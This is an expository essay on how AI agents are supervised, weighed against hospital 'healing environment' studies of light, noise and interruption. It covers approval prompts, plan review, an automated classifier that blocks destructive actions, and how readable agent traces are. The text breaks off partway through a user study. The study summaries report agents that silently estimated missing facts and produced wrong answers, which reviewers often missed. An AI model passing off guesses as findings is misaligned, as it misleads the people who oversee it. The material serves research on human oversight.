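# Reducing Load and Interruption versus Adding Checks in the Oversight of AI Systems

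## The healing-environment principle and the question it raises about AI

A healing environment is a care setting designed to lower the stress it puts on patients, families and staff. Architects and nursing researchers who favour the idea treat quiet, daylight, clean air and privacy as part of hospital care. They try to remove stressors, meaning conditions of the setting that make error more likely, such as noise, poor light, interruption or overload. Many of them expect hospitals built this way to have fewer medical errors as well as faster recoveries.

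People who supervise AI systems also work in a designed environment, which consists mostly of a screen, a stream of output and a series of requests for permission. If removing stressors makes nurses and pharmacists more accurate, it might do the same for these supervisors, perhaps at lower cost than another layer of checking. It is unclear how much the hospital research supports that hope, because it offers less evidence about errors than its reputation suggests.

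### Nightingale and the window study

In *Notes on Nursing* (1859), the English nursing reformer Florence Nightingale argued that much of the suffering people blame on disease comes instead from a lack of fresh air, light, warmth, quiet or cleanliness, or from carelessness about food. She blamed buildings and administrators as well as nurses, since bad arrangements often made it "impossible to nurse". In her chapter on noise, she wrote that sudden or intermittent noise does more harm than continuous noise, and that a slight but unnecessary sound does more harm than a much louder necessary one. She also warned against interrupting a sick person with a thought that requires a decision.

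Most of this concerns patients, but Nightingale added that the rule about interruption "applies to the well quite as much as to the sick". She said that everyone she had known who lived with constant interruption for years eventually muddled their intellect away. She based this on long experience and a theory of decomposing "nervous matter" that nobody now holds, and she had no measurements to support it.

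After the discovery that germs cause disease, hospital designers focused on infection control and, later, on equipment. Esther Sternberg, a physician at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Scientific American that in 1984 people took for granted that hospitals were "noisy, smelly, disorienting mazes". She called the study published that year "groundbreaking".

In *View Through a Window May Influence Recovery from Surgery*, the design researcher Roger Ulrich (1984) studied the records of patients who had their gallbladders removed at a 200-bed suburban hospital in Pennsylvania between 1972 and 1981. Some windows in one wing looked out on a small stand of trees and others on a brown brick wall. The rooms hardly differed otherwise, and the hospital assigned them as they became vacant. Ulrich matched 23 patients who had the tree view with 23 who had the wall view, on sex, age, smoking,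 weight and several other characteristics. A nurse then extracted the data without knowing which view each patient had.

Patients facing the trees went home after 7.96 days on average, compared with 8.70 days for those facing the wall. From the second to the fifth day after surgery, the patients facing the trees took fewer moderate and strong doses of painkiller and more weak ones. Nurses also wrote fewer negative remarks about them, 1.13 per patient compared with 3.96.

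The study was careful, but its sample was small. For length of stay, Ulrich reported a one-sided p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the view had no effect) of 0.025. The more usual two-sided value is just under 0.05, so the result only narrowly meets the conventional threshold. The nurses' stations were also somewhat closer to the wall-view rooms, which may have affected how often nurses looked in and what they wrote down. Ulrich warned against extending the finding to other views or patients, because a featureless brick wall is unusually dull and a bored long-term patient might do better with a view of a busy street.

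Retellings have been less cautious. In the Scientific American account, the tree-view patients healed a day faster and had fewer complications. In the study, the gap was about three-quarters of a day, and the difference in minor complications was not statistically significant (Ulrich had excluded patients with serious ones). More importantly, Ulrich counted days, doses and remarks but not staff mistakes, so the field's founding study provides no evidence about error.

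### Two claims inside one principle

The principle combines two claims that need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other. The recovery claim is that patients under less stress get better sooner or suffer less. The error claim is that staff in better working conditions make fewer mistakes. Only the error claim is relevant to AI oversight, which involves no patients.

Two large literature reviews made the principle respectable among hospital planners, under the name of evidence-based design. For the first, Ulrich, Zimring and colleagues (2004) searched several thousand articles for the Center for Health Design, a nonprofit that promotes research-based hospital building. They expected to find about 125 rigorous studies and found more than 600. They concluded that better buildings could make hospitals safer and better places to heal and work.

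The 600 studies are spread very unevenly across topics. More than 120 link the building to infection. More than 130 references deal with hospital noise, and most of the research on the effects of noise concerns patients. Ulrich and colleagues identified three rigorous studies of how environmental factors such as lighting, distraction and interruption affect medication errors, and they said that few researchers had examined staff stress in detail. The claim that staff make fewer mistakes in calmer hospitals therefore rests on a very small part of the 600 studies.

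Four years later Ulrich, Zimring and colleagues (2008) repeated the search more thoroughly in *A Review of the Research Literature on Evidence-Based Healthcare Design (Part I)*. They found relatively few randomised trials and gave a good reason. A hospital that converts a two-bed intensive care room into single rooms also changes the number of sinks per bed and possibly the ventilation, so nobody can tell which change affected the outcome. The exceptions were mostly trials of interventions on patients. Several of these tested showing patients scenes of nature during painful procedures, which strengthens the recovery claim.

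The body of the 2008 review is more cautious about the error claim than its abstract. Ulrich and colleagues called the evidence on interruption limited and relied on a single pharmacy study for the effect of light. They also reported that most experiments with noise during surgical or diagnostic tasks had found no significant effect, though these were mainly simulations.

The most striking error figure in both reviews comes from Methodist Hospital in Indianapolis, which replaced two-bed coronary intensive care rooms with single rooms where patients could stay as their condition changed. Transfers between rooms fell by 90% and medication errors by 67%. This is a before-and-after comparison at one hospital that changed many things at once. It also offers little evidence about calm surroundings, because Ulrich and colleagues attributed the gain to having fewer transfers, each of which brings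 delays, lost information and gaps in communication between staff. Removing these occasions for error is closer to reducing load than to making the surroundings calmer.

The error claim has a respectable theory behind it. The psychologist James Reason distinguished the slip a person makes at the bedside from the latent conditions that make such a slip likely, which can go unnoticed in an organisation for years. Managers create some of these conditions, such as work overload and staff shortages, and designers create others, such as noise and cramped space. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, draws on Reason's work. It advises hospitals to eliminate the conditions that produce cognitive errors and to help caregivers stop or correct an error before it does harm. The handbook does not rank these two recommendations,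 though someone with a limited budget has to.

### How people supervise AI systems in 2026

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with its software and the people who supervise it. A reviewer is any person who approves, inspects or monitors what the system does. Supervision of agents matters most here. Agents are AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools, for example by editing files or running commands on a computer. Programmers adopted them early, and Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has most of the current forms of oversight.

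The most detailed form is approving individual actions. In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the software shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and waits for a person to allow or refuse the action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers must make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to these prompts, often in the middle of other work. Users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls what tends to follow "approval fatigue".

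A reviewer can instead judge a plan. In plan mode the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user accepts. The user can accept the plan and let the agent run, accept it but check each edit, or send it back for more work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of prompts. Anthropic takes this gap as a sign that people review plans more carefully than prompts. That may well be right, but plans also leave more room for differences of taste, and a rejection rate is weak evidence of vigilance unless we know how many of the items deserved rejection.

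Inspection of finished work comes later still. The agent edits freely within a folder, and the developer then reads a "diff", a display of which lines have changed. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The participants discussed this kind of oversight most. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others skimmed the code or read the test results instead. Several complained that code they had not written took longer to understand, and that they had to review everything again after each round of corrections.

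Finally, one person may have several agents at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers who must oversee agents across several tasks and projects under time pressure. At Nuro, according to Anthropic, research agents run overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. People seem to rarely watch agents continuously. Most of the developers in the interview study never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and noticed trouble from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Those interviews took place in July and August 2025 and concerned fairly small tasks, so they are weak evidence of what people do now that agents run for hours.

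Before the agent did anything, the same developers also wrote standing instructions, listed actions it must never take and cut large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues count this preparation as oversight. It matters for the comparison below because an hour of it can save several hours of review.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a second model, called a classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic has since made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, but it warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace human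 review of sensitive operations.

### The two remedies

The remedy that hospital designers would recognise is to reduce load and interruption. Load is the number and difficulty of the decisions a reviewer or model must handle in a given time. An interruption is an outside event that makes someone stop a task before finishing it, whereas a distraction draws attention without stopping the task. A ringing telephone is a distraction to a pharmacist, and it becomes an interruption if the pharmacist stops work to answer it. For a reviewer of AI, reducing load and interruption might mean fewer approval prompts, prompts held until a natural pause, smaller changes to read, or fewer agents per person.

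The alternative is to add capability checks. A capability check is a test or gate for deciding whether a person, a model or a piece of output is good enough. It can take any of three forms:

- **Tests of ability before the work.** A company may run a model on a benchmark (a standard set of problems) before using it, or examine a reviewer's knowledge. One developer in the interview study shipped a feature in Go, a programming language unknown to that developer a month earlier. The developer had read every line and found that they "looked legit". A test of the reviewer would be aimed at exactly this case.
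- **A second reviewer.** This may be a person or another model. One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. How much safer that made the work depends on whether the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Automated verification during the work.** Software tests belong here, and so does the classifier in auto mode.

In practice the remedies overlap. An approval prompt is a check on the agent and an interruption to the person, so a company that adds prompts for safety also adds load. Auto mode removes most of the prompts and puts an automated check in their place. If accidents become rarer after a team switches to it, the team cannot tell from the improvement alone whether the lighter load or the automated check caused it. A fair test would change one and hold the other constant.

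### The question

For the same effort, does reducing load and interruption lower the number of uncaught errors more than adding checks does? Effort here means everything a remedy takes, including reviewers' hours, money, computing and delay. An uncaught error is a wrong output or harmful action that takes effect because neither a person nor an automated check stopped it.

If an agent takes N actions, a share p of them are harmful, and oversight as a whole misses a share m of the harmful ones (the miss rate), the expected number of uncaught errors is N × p × m. Reducing a reviewer's load can lower m. A second reviewer or an automated check also lowers m by catching some of what the first reviewer missed. Reducing the load on the model, or choosing a more able model, can lower p.

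In a hypothetical case, an agent performs 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and an overloaded reviewer misses half of the harmful ones, so five get through. If fewer prompts and interruptions cut the miss rate to 30%, three would get through. If the reviewer's conditions stayed the same but an automated check stopped three of the five, two would get through. The check does better here, provided it costs no more than reducing the prompts and interruptions and catches the kinds of errors the reviewer misses. If it mostly stops actions the reviewer would have refused anyway, it adds very little. The check would also flag or block some harmless actions, and each of these false alarms that goes back to a person for a decision is another interruption.

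## How people who supervise AI differ from patients and from nurses

The case for applying the healing-environment principle to AI oversight is an argument by analogy. It has three premises:

1. Working conditions cause part of the error that hospital staff make.
2. A reviewer's task resembles the staff's task, so similar conditions should cause similar errors.
3. An employer or designer can remove those conditions without removing the work.

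If all three are true, removing the conditions should reduce the number of errors that reviewers let through.

That conclusion is fairly modest. If bad conditions cause a share c of a reviewer's misses, removing those conditions lowers the miss rate from m to m × (1 − c). In the hypothetical case above, a reviewer missed five of ten harmful actions. If bad conditions caused a fifth of those misses, perfect conditions would let the reviewer stop one more action, and four would still get through. So even if the argument is sound, improving conditions could do less than adding a good automated check.

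### How much of the hospital evidence concerns staff

The first premise is very probably true, since few people doubt that exhausted or constantly interrupted staff make more mistakes. The size of c is much less certain, and the healing-environment literature is a poor source for estimating it. Huisman, Morales and colleagues reviewed that literature in *Building and Environment* in 2012. According to a summary by the Center for Health Design (2017), they examined 65 articles, of which 28 were systematic reviews or randomised trials. Of those 28, 86% concerned patients and families and 14% staff, or 24 and four articles.

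The findings on staff were about navigating large hospitals and about the height and wheels of beds. Huisman and colleagues accepted that noise could hamper work but found no strong study of this.

The split exaggerates the neglect of staff error, because the summary lists "reduction of errors" under patient outcomes, even though a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug has made a staff error. The exaggeration is small, since only two design features appear under "reduction of errors", identical rooms and better lighting.

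### Who corresponds to whom

In the analogy, the reviewer corresponds to the nurse or pharmacist. The patient corresponds to whoever is harmed when an AI error gets through, such as a customer whose records leak or a company that loses a database. Most of the strong hospital studies measured patients, who have no counterpart among reviewers.

People who supervise AI also resemble hospital staff only loosely. A pharmacist doesn't prescribe the drugs or take them, whereas a developer who runs a coding agent often requests the work, checks it and deals with the consequences. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how the user of an agent must pursue a goal while also granting permissions, judging accuracy and foreseeing harm. Someone who wants the job finished has a motive to approve the next step, and improving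 their working conditions will not remove it.

### Comfort as a goal and as a means

Patients' comfort is a goal in itself, so a hospital that lets them control the temperature and light in their rooms has done them some good even if they go home no sooner. Reviewers deserve decent conditions too, but for preventing errors, their comfort matters only if it helps them miss less.

Comfort and accuracy can also conflict. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (Mihalache and Szostak, 2025), a chapter on designing tools for content moderators, recommends software that interrupts a moderator's "flow" with reminders to take a break. Mitchell and colleagues want developers of agents to build in "strategic points of friction", arguing that smooth and agreeable interactions can remove the effort that independent judgement requires. If they are right, reviewers may not catch the most errors with the interface they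 find most pleasant.

Both proposals draw on research in other settings, and neither includes a test on reviewers' errors, so they are reasons for doubt rather than findings. Still, this difference between patients and reviewers weakens the analogy.

### Acting and detecting

Nurses watch for trouble, but much of their work is taking action, and a typical medication error is an action that went wrong, such as giving a dose twice. Reviewers mostly look for faults in something they did not make. Their typical error is to let a bad item pass, often without ever finding out.

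The hospital job closest to supervising AI is the pharmacist's final check. The pharmacist compares a filled prescription with the doctor's order, then releases it or sends it back. Nearly all the prescriptions are correct, somebody else has often filled them, and more are waiting. A reviewer facing a series of approval prompts is in much the same position. Because the reviewer's job is to detect errors rather than carry out the task, pharmacists are a better comparison than nurses, and studies of dispensing should count for more here than studies of the ward.

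Even so, the pharmacist has the advantage of a doctor's order to check the bottle against. Mitchell and colleagues note that the long texts and programs AI systems produce often have no single correct answer to check against. A reviewer who doesn't know what a correct program would look like won't learn it from having fewer interruptions. Pharmacists and AI reviewers also both watch for rare faults, and attention to rare faults tends to fade even in calm conditions.

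### Output that arrives faster than anyone can review it

The third premise holds for noise and glare, which a building manager can reduce without changing any prescriptions. It is less certain for load, because much of the load is the material that the reviewer has to judge. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person overseeing an agent would have to follow its written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it produces. Agents generate all this faster than people can properly review it.

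Hospitals have overwhelming days too, but the number of beds and the speed at which doctors can write prescriptions limit a ward's workload. A team using AI can start more agents whenever it likes. Suppose the agents produce 120 changes an hour and a reviewer can examine 30 of them properly. If a better office makes the reviewer 20% faster, they can examine 36. The share examined properly rises from 25% to 30%, and the other 70% still get a glance or nothing.

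But software also lets designers control how many of the 120 changes reach a person, and when. They can group related changes, hold back trivial ones or make the agents wait for the reviewer. Hospital architects mostly lack this control, since they cannot reduce the number of doses a ward needs. The nearest hospital equivalent is the fall in transfers at Methodist Hospital. The speed of AI therefore weakens the case for better surroundings and strengthens the case for reducing load, provided something else catches the faults in changes the reviewer no longer sees.

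Some load also contributes nothing to the judgement. Mihalache and Szostak describe moderators who open several windows to consult a policy or a user's history, wait for slow tools and copy case details by hand. A designer can remove this effort without hiding anything the moderator needs, so the third premise holds completely here. Mihalache and Szostak add that so much switching breaks concentration and introduces errors, which is plausible, but they give no figures.

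### Handing part of the job to a machine

A reviewer can also pass some decisions to a machine, as users of auto mode do when a classifier checks actions for them. Experience in content moderation suggests that the harder decisions will be left to the person. According to Mihalache and Szostak, as automation takes over the straightforward cases, human moderators mostly receive "gray area" material, which requires them to interpret detailed policies, cultural context and the rules of particular countries. The reviewer's load may therefore hardly change, even with fewer decisions to make.

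Miss rates can be misleading when a machine takes over the easy cases. Suppose there are 100 harmful items, 80 of them easy to recognise and 20 hard. A reviewer who misses 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones has an overall miss rate of 4.8%. If a machine takes over all the easy ones, the reviewer's miss rate rises to 20%, even though the reviewer is just as careful as before. With more time for each item, the same reviewer might miss three of the hard ones instead of four, lowering the rate to 15%. That is an improvement, but anyone comparing 15% with the original 4.8% would conclude that oversight had got worse.

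People who supervise AI may also gradually lose the skills they need to intervene. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee agents. They cite studies of lost skill and misplaced trust among users of AI, but many of those users do other kinds of work, so the size of the effect on reviewers is uncertain.

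Reviewers of AI systems can hand some of their work to a classifier, which on balance weakens the analogy with nurses. A nurse who is no longer interrupted by phone calls during a drug round still gives the same doses to the same patients, whereas a reviewer who uses a classifier makes fewer and different decisions. Conditions that suited the reviewer's old job may therefore not suit the new one.

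### People who review disturbing material

Reviewers most resemble patients when the material they review can harm them. Content moderators decide what may stay on social media platforms, and some of them look at violence, child abuse and hate speech every day. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators often have to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift.

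Red-teamers test AI models by provoking them into harmful output. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that playing a malicious user may cause distress in addition to any caused by seeing the output. They cite reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, although participants in one Anthropic project felt positive about the work.

For these people, as for patients, comfort is a goal in itself. Their work is also a severe test of the third premise, because they have to examine the thing that causes their stress. Several research teams have tried to reduce the distress while preserving the information, and most measured accuracy as well as mood.

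Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested image filters during live review work at Google. Moderators reviewed unfiltered images for two weeks, then greyed or blurred ones for two weeks. Greying raised positive mood among the 76 people who tried it. Blurring lowered positive mood among another 37, who found it frustrating. Neither filter changed negative mood. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), summarizing the trial in *HateBuffer*, report that performance did not suffer. Because the trial compared the same people before and after, greying may have helped partly because moderators expected it to, though those who disliked the blur could have had the same expectation.

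Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested blurring on paid online workers, who sorted images into categories such as sexual, graphic or safe. A blur that the workers could not remove reduced accuracy by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at high strength. (Das and colleagues cite the Google trial as finding a similar loss, which appears to be a mistake.) When workers could uncover a small region by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate as people who saw unblurred images, and no slower.

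That hover design also seemed to make the work less draining. Only 18% of those who used it agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by the work, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images and 51% of those who had to click to uncover each region. These answers are predictions about a job, made after looking at nine images, and the differences in workers' overall balance of good and bad feelings were not statistically significant. Das and colleagues report that the Google moderators could also remove the blur by hovering but still found it irritating. The hover design may therefore suit professionals less well than it suited online workers.

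In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed ten videos of car crashes to each of 280 online workers, with 40 workers in each condition. The workers answered three factual questions about each crash, such as how many cars it involved, and rated their emotions before and after.

| What the workers saw | Negative emotions that rose, out of 10 | Correct answers, out of 30 |
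|---|---|---|
| Plain videos | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blurred videos | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyed videos | 6 | 21.1 |
| Videos turned into cartoons | 0 | 13.2 |
| Plain videos and a motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Plain videos and a motivational video | 6 | 22.9 |
| Plain videos with pleasant ones in between | 1 | 21.1 |

The cartoon filter prevented any significant rise in negative emotion, but it also hid much of what the workers needed to see. Pleasant videos of landscapes and baby animals protected mood almost as well, and workers who watched them gave about one fewer correct answer, a difference that chance could easily explain. The counts of emotions are rough, because Lee and colleagues tested twenty emotions in each group and counted any rise that passed the usual significance threshold. The difference between six emotions rising and none is probably meaningful, but the difference between five and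 six is not.

Park and colleagues altered text instead of pictures. Their 80 participants, in four groups of 20, moderated 100 comments from Korean news sites, half of them hateful. For some groups, software hid the target of the comment or replaced insults with milder wording, and one group could click to see the originals. Three quarters of the people who read the milder wording said it had protected their wellbeing. Yet their mood and fatigue worsened about as much as in the group that read the unaltered comments. This is a good reason not to judge a working environment by asking people whether it helps them.

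The miss rate was 38% with unaltered comments, 33% with milder wording, 29% when participants could also reveal the originals, and 46% with hidden targets alone. None of these differences was statistically significant. The two groups with the lowest miss rates took about 40% longer, so even if their advantage is real, it may come from slower reading rather than lower distress.

Techniques that don't change the material have also had disappointing results. Some journalists are advised to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence of protection*, tested this with 202 online workers in a simulated moderation task and found no effect on mood, anxiety or intrusive thoughts.

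Pleasant images may also help professionals less than they helped the workers in the car-crash experiment. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe versus Aww*, asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented posts, and showed them baby animals or landscapes during breaks. The pictures mostly did not help, and people who had worked longer as moderators had a more negative experience. Cook and colleagues suspect that distress accumulated over a career cancels out most of the benefit. If so, an hour-long experiment cannot show whether relieving that distress would eventually make moderators more accurate, and even the Google trial tested each filter for only two weeks.

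## Light, noise and the display of what has to be checked

The heavy blur that Das and colleagues tested made workers less accurate by hiding part of what they had to judge. Dim light can similarly cause a pharmacist to misread the strength on a correct and complete bottle label, or to overlook a line of small print.

Designers of healing environments usually have a different cause of error in mind, which is discomfort that wears people down until they make mistakes. Poor visibility needs a different remedy, because making a pharmacist comfortable won't help them read a label in the dark, while a good lamp may let them read it even if they are irritated. Noise cannot make print harder to read, so if it causes errors in a pharmacy, it must do so in some other way, such as by breaking concentration or drowning out speech.

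### Light on the checking counter

*Illumination and errors in dispensing* (Buchanan and colleagues, 1991) reports the most useful experiment on light, which was run in a busy Army outpatient pharmacy. The researchers used extra fluorescent lamps and filters to set the light in the prescription-checking area at 45 foot-candles, the pharmacy's normal level, or at 102 or 146. (A foot-candle is about 11 lux.) They assigned each level at random to seven of 21 consecutive weekdays, and counted errors by watching the pharmacists openly and by reviewing prescriptions afterwards.

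Five pharmacists dispensed 10,888 prescriptions during the study, and 369 of them (3.39%) had an error in the contents or the label. The error rate was 3.8% under lighting of 45 foot-candles and 2.6% at 146, a reduction of nearly a third. In *Physical Environments That Promote Safe Medication Use*, the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets standards for medicines, presents this as a rise in accuracy from 96.2% to 97.4%, which makes the improvement look smaller.

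Buchanan and colleagues changed the light where pharmacists checked prescriptions, so the result most likely reflects pharmacists catching more mistakes rather than anyone making fewer. If so, the miss rate fell by about a third, and c, the share of misses caused by bad conditions, was at least that large in this pharmacy. This result is among the hospital findings closest to the work of an AI reviewer.

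One weakness of the experiment is that the light stayed the same all day, so it compares seven days at one level with seven days at another. The result for the middle level is also odd. If the pharmacists filled about as many prescriptions at each level, the overall rate implies an error rate of about 3.8% at 102 foot-candles, the same as at 45. Doubling the light would then have had no effect, although tripling it greatly reduced errors. Brighter light also did not remove the effect of load, since each pharmacist's error rate rose with the number of prescriptions that day at all three levels.

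Varadarajan (2011), in *The Effect Of Illumination On Medication Preparation Errors*, found a larger effect among seven nurses in a long-term care home. She fixed a lamp to the medication cart and randomly assigned 6,758 doses to one of three light levels. The nurses made errors in 8.5% of doses at the usual 30 foot-candles and 4.3% at 145. Light level was significantly related to omitted doses and to doses in the wrong form, such as a capsule instead of a tablet. A nurse could plausibly make either mistake by misreading. But Varadarajan watched the nurses herself and could see how bright the lamp was, which may have influenced what she counted as an error.

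*The Impact of Lighting and Typography on Medication Prescription Reading Errors* (Aghaei, Askaripoor and colleagues, 2025) measured misreading directly in a laboratory, where 30 Iranian nurses read printed prescriptions aloud. They made up to 28% fewer errors at 500 lux than at 150 lux, the level in their hospital's medication rooms. Enlarging the type from 9 points to 11 reduced errors by 12.5%, and enlarging it to 13 reduced them by 15%. The choice of font made no significant difference. The brighter setting in this study was about the same as the dim setting in the Army pharmacy, so neither figure is a reliable general threshold.

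Flynn and colleagues measured more directly how often staff caught mistakes in 50 American pharmacies. According to the Center for Health Design's summary of *Medication Dispensing Errors in Community Pharmacies* (2002), observers inspected 5,784 prescriptions. They counted 91 errors that staff had missed and 74 "near errors" that staff had caught and corrected. Staff therefore missed 55% of the mistakes. They caught 54% where the inspection area had more than 94 foot-candles of light, and 35% where it had less.

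That gap is large, but nobody assigned the pharmacies their lighting, so something else may explain it. Pharmacies that kept each patient's prescriptions together in a bin also caught 55% of mistakes, compared with 35% elsewhere. A well-run pharmacy may have good lamps, plenty of bins and careful staff, and with only 165 mistakes to study, it is hard to say which of these mattered. The Army experiment is better evidence that light itself makes a difference.

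### Noise in the pharmacy

Flynn and colleagues (1996), in *Relationships between ambient sounds and the accuracy of pharmacists' prescription-filling performance*, did not find that pharmacists were more accurate when the pharmacy was quieter. They videotaped 13 hospital pharmacists for 23 workdays, while an investigator compared 5,072 filled prescriptions with the doctors' orders and found errors in 3.23%. They then selected 31 pairs of prescription sets, each pair from the same pharmacist and with the same number of prescriptions in both sets, but with an error in only one.

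According to the Center for Health Design's summary of the study, pharmacists heard 16.5 unpredictable sounds a minute while filling the sets with errors and 18.0 while filling the sets without. For sounds they could control, the figures were 7.07 and 8.13. Predictable and uncontrollable sounds made no difference. Several kinds of sound were therefore associated with fewer errors, and no kind was associated with more.

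Flynn and colleagues also reported that errors rose with loudness up to a point and then fell. This result is weaker than it looks in the abstract, because the effect of average loudness was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Half hours with higher peak levels did have significantly fewer errors.

USP suggests that people may need some stimulation to stay alert, which would fit repetitive work like filling prescriptions. But the cause could also run the other way, because a pharmacist struggling with a difficult prescription may talk and move about less, and so make fewer sounds when an error is most likely. The study also had no quiet condition. Average loudness ranged from 58 to 70 decibels, above USP's recommended limit of 50 for places where staff handle medicines.

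In the later study of 50 pharmacies, staff caught a significantly smaller share of mistakes when the sound level was above 75 decibels. But when the noise came from a radio or television, as it did 83% of the time, they caught a significantly larger share, 54%. People may find it easy to ignore a radio they chose to switch on, or pharmacies that allow one may differ in other ways.

Research outside pharmacies suggests that noise harms performance, but it is not conclusive. Of 58 studies that USP cites, 29 found that noise worsened performance, seven found that it improved it, and 22 found neither. USP chose its 50-decibel limit so that staff could hear spoken information accurately. That is a good reason for quiet on a ward, but it hardly applies to someone working alone and reading an agent's output. There is more reason to limit sounds that make people stop work, because interruptions are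 associated with more dispensing errors.

### Glare and reading from a screen

Very little evidence shows that glare causes errors in health care, although advice about avoiding it is plentiful. USP tells pharmacies to position lights so that they do not reflect in computer monitors, but gives no error figures. Evidence on light in general is also limited. A review summarised by the Center for Health Design (2015) found only seven empirical studies of medication errors that met its criteria.

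The most relevant experiment simulated office work in a laboratory. In *Visual and psychological stress during computer work in healthy, young females*, Mork, Falkenberg and colleagues (2018) asked 43 Norwegian students to find spelling errors in text on a screen. In some of the ten-minute sessions, two large lamps behind the screen imitated a bright window. The students found the glare unpleasant, blinked more and bent their heads forward, and blood flow in their shoulder muscles increased. But they marked about 84% of the errors with or without glare, and the glare did not slow their reading. Time pressure and a visible camera made them feel stressed but did not change their accuracy either.

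The task was proofreading, which resembles reviewing an agent's work more closely than any task in the pharmacy studies does. But the result doesn't show that glare is harmless. The students were young and had good eyesight, worked for only ten minutes at a time, and had a spelling error to find on about every third line. Mork and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which glare slowed reading.

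*Examination of distraction and discomfort caused by using glare monitors* (Akimoto and Miyake, 2023) compared glossy and matt screens and found no difference in reading time or in how legible people thought the text was. Readers' eyes rested longer on each point when the screen was glossy. However, the study placed the text where no reflections fell and did not measure errors.

Bright rooms may not help people who read from screens. Unlike a label, a monitor supplies its own light, and room light falling on it can reduce the contrast. Radiologists have traditionally worked in dim rooms for this reason, but the loss of contrast may not matter much on modern monitors. Joyce, Kassar and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing light to the reading room*, had four specialists look for bleeding in 42 brain scans, first in a bright room and again more than six months later in a dim one. The specialists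 detected 97.4% of the cases of bleeding both times. With four readers, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

A company that wants the people who review its AI systems to miss less has little reason to start by changing the lighting or noise in the room. There is good evidence that better light helps people who read print or handle pills, but not that it helps people who read from a screen. Glare is worth fixing because it is uncomfortable, but any effect on accuracy is unproven. Very loud noise may impair checking, but the pharmacy evidence gives no reason to insist on silence.

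### The legibility of an agent's record

For a reviewer of AI agents, a badly presented trace is the equivalent of a dimly lit label. A trace is the record an agent displays of its reasoning and actions, often with screenshots and summaries. It can contain everything the reviewer needs and still be so long that the reviewer overlooks the one line that matters.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people to diagnose errors in a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. Many found the text too long, repetitive and badly organised, and they lost track when the model went back and corrected itself. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated summaries of one model's reasoning as easier to follow than the raw text. But readers may still overlook errors in a summary they find easier to follow.

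*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps people find errors. Its three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web and runs code for the user.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an annual aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child ticket price, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

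Participants called the traces verbose and repetitive, which may have helped hide the errors. But the study did not compare them with shorter traces, and some participants noticed a problem and carried on. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants saw the agent's answer and decided whether it was right, and they could still consult the full trace.

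| Summary shown to participants | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7 min 7 s |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 4 min 54 s |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9 min 2 s |

The checklist stated what had to be true for the answer to be right, and then what the agent had assumed. It seemed to work best, but each summary format was tested on a different set of tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. People also spent the most time with the checklist and went back to the full trace most often when using it, and the extra time may have mattered more than the format.

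When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because it showed a sensible plan but little detail about how the agent had carried it out.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the user to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes for each answer.

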